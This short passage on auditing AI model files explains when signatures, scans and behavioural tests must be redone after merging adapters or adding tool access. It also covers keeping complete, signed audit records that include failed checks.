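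Suppose a company has audited a model and then merges an adapter into it. The publisher's signature on the base file is still valid but doesn't cover the merged weights. The company has to sign the new file, compare it with the base, and repeat the scans and behavioural tests. If the company instead gives the model access to email, the scans still apply because the weights haven't changed, but it has to repeat the behavioural tests because the model can now do something that nobody tested.

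The record should also include failed and inconclusive checks. If an auditor runs five scanners and records only the four that found nothing, a later reader will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The auditor should sign the finished record and store a copy where the people being audited can't edit it.
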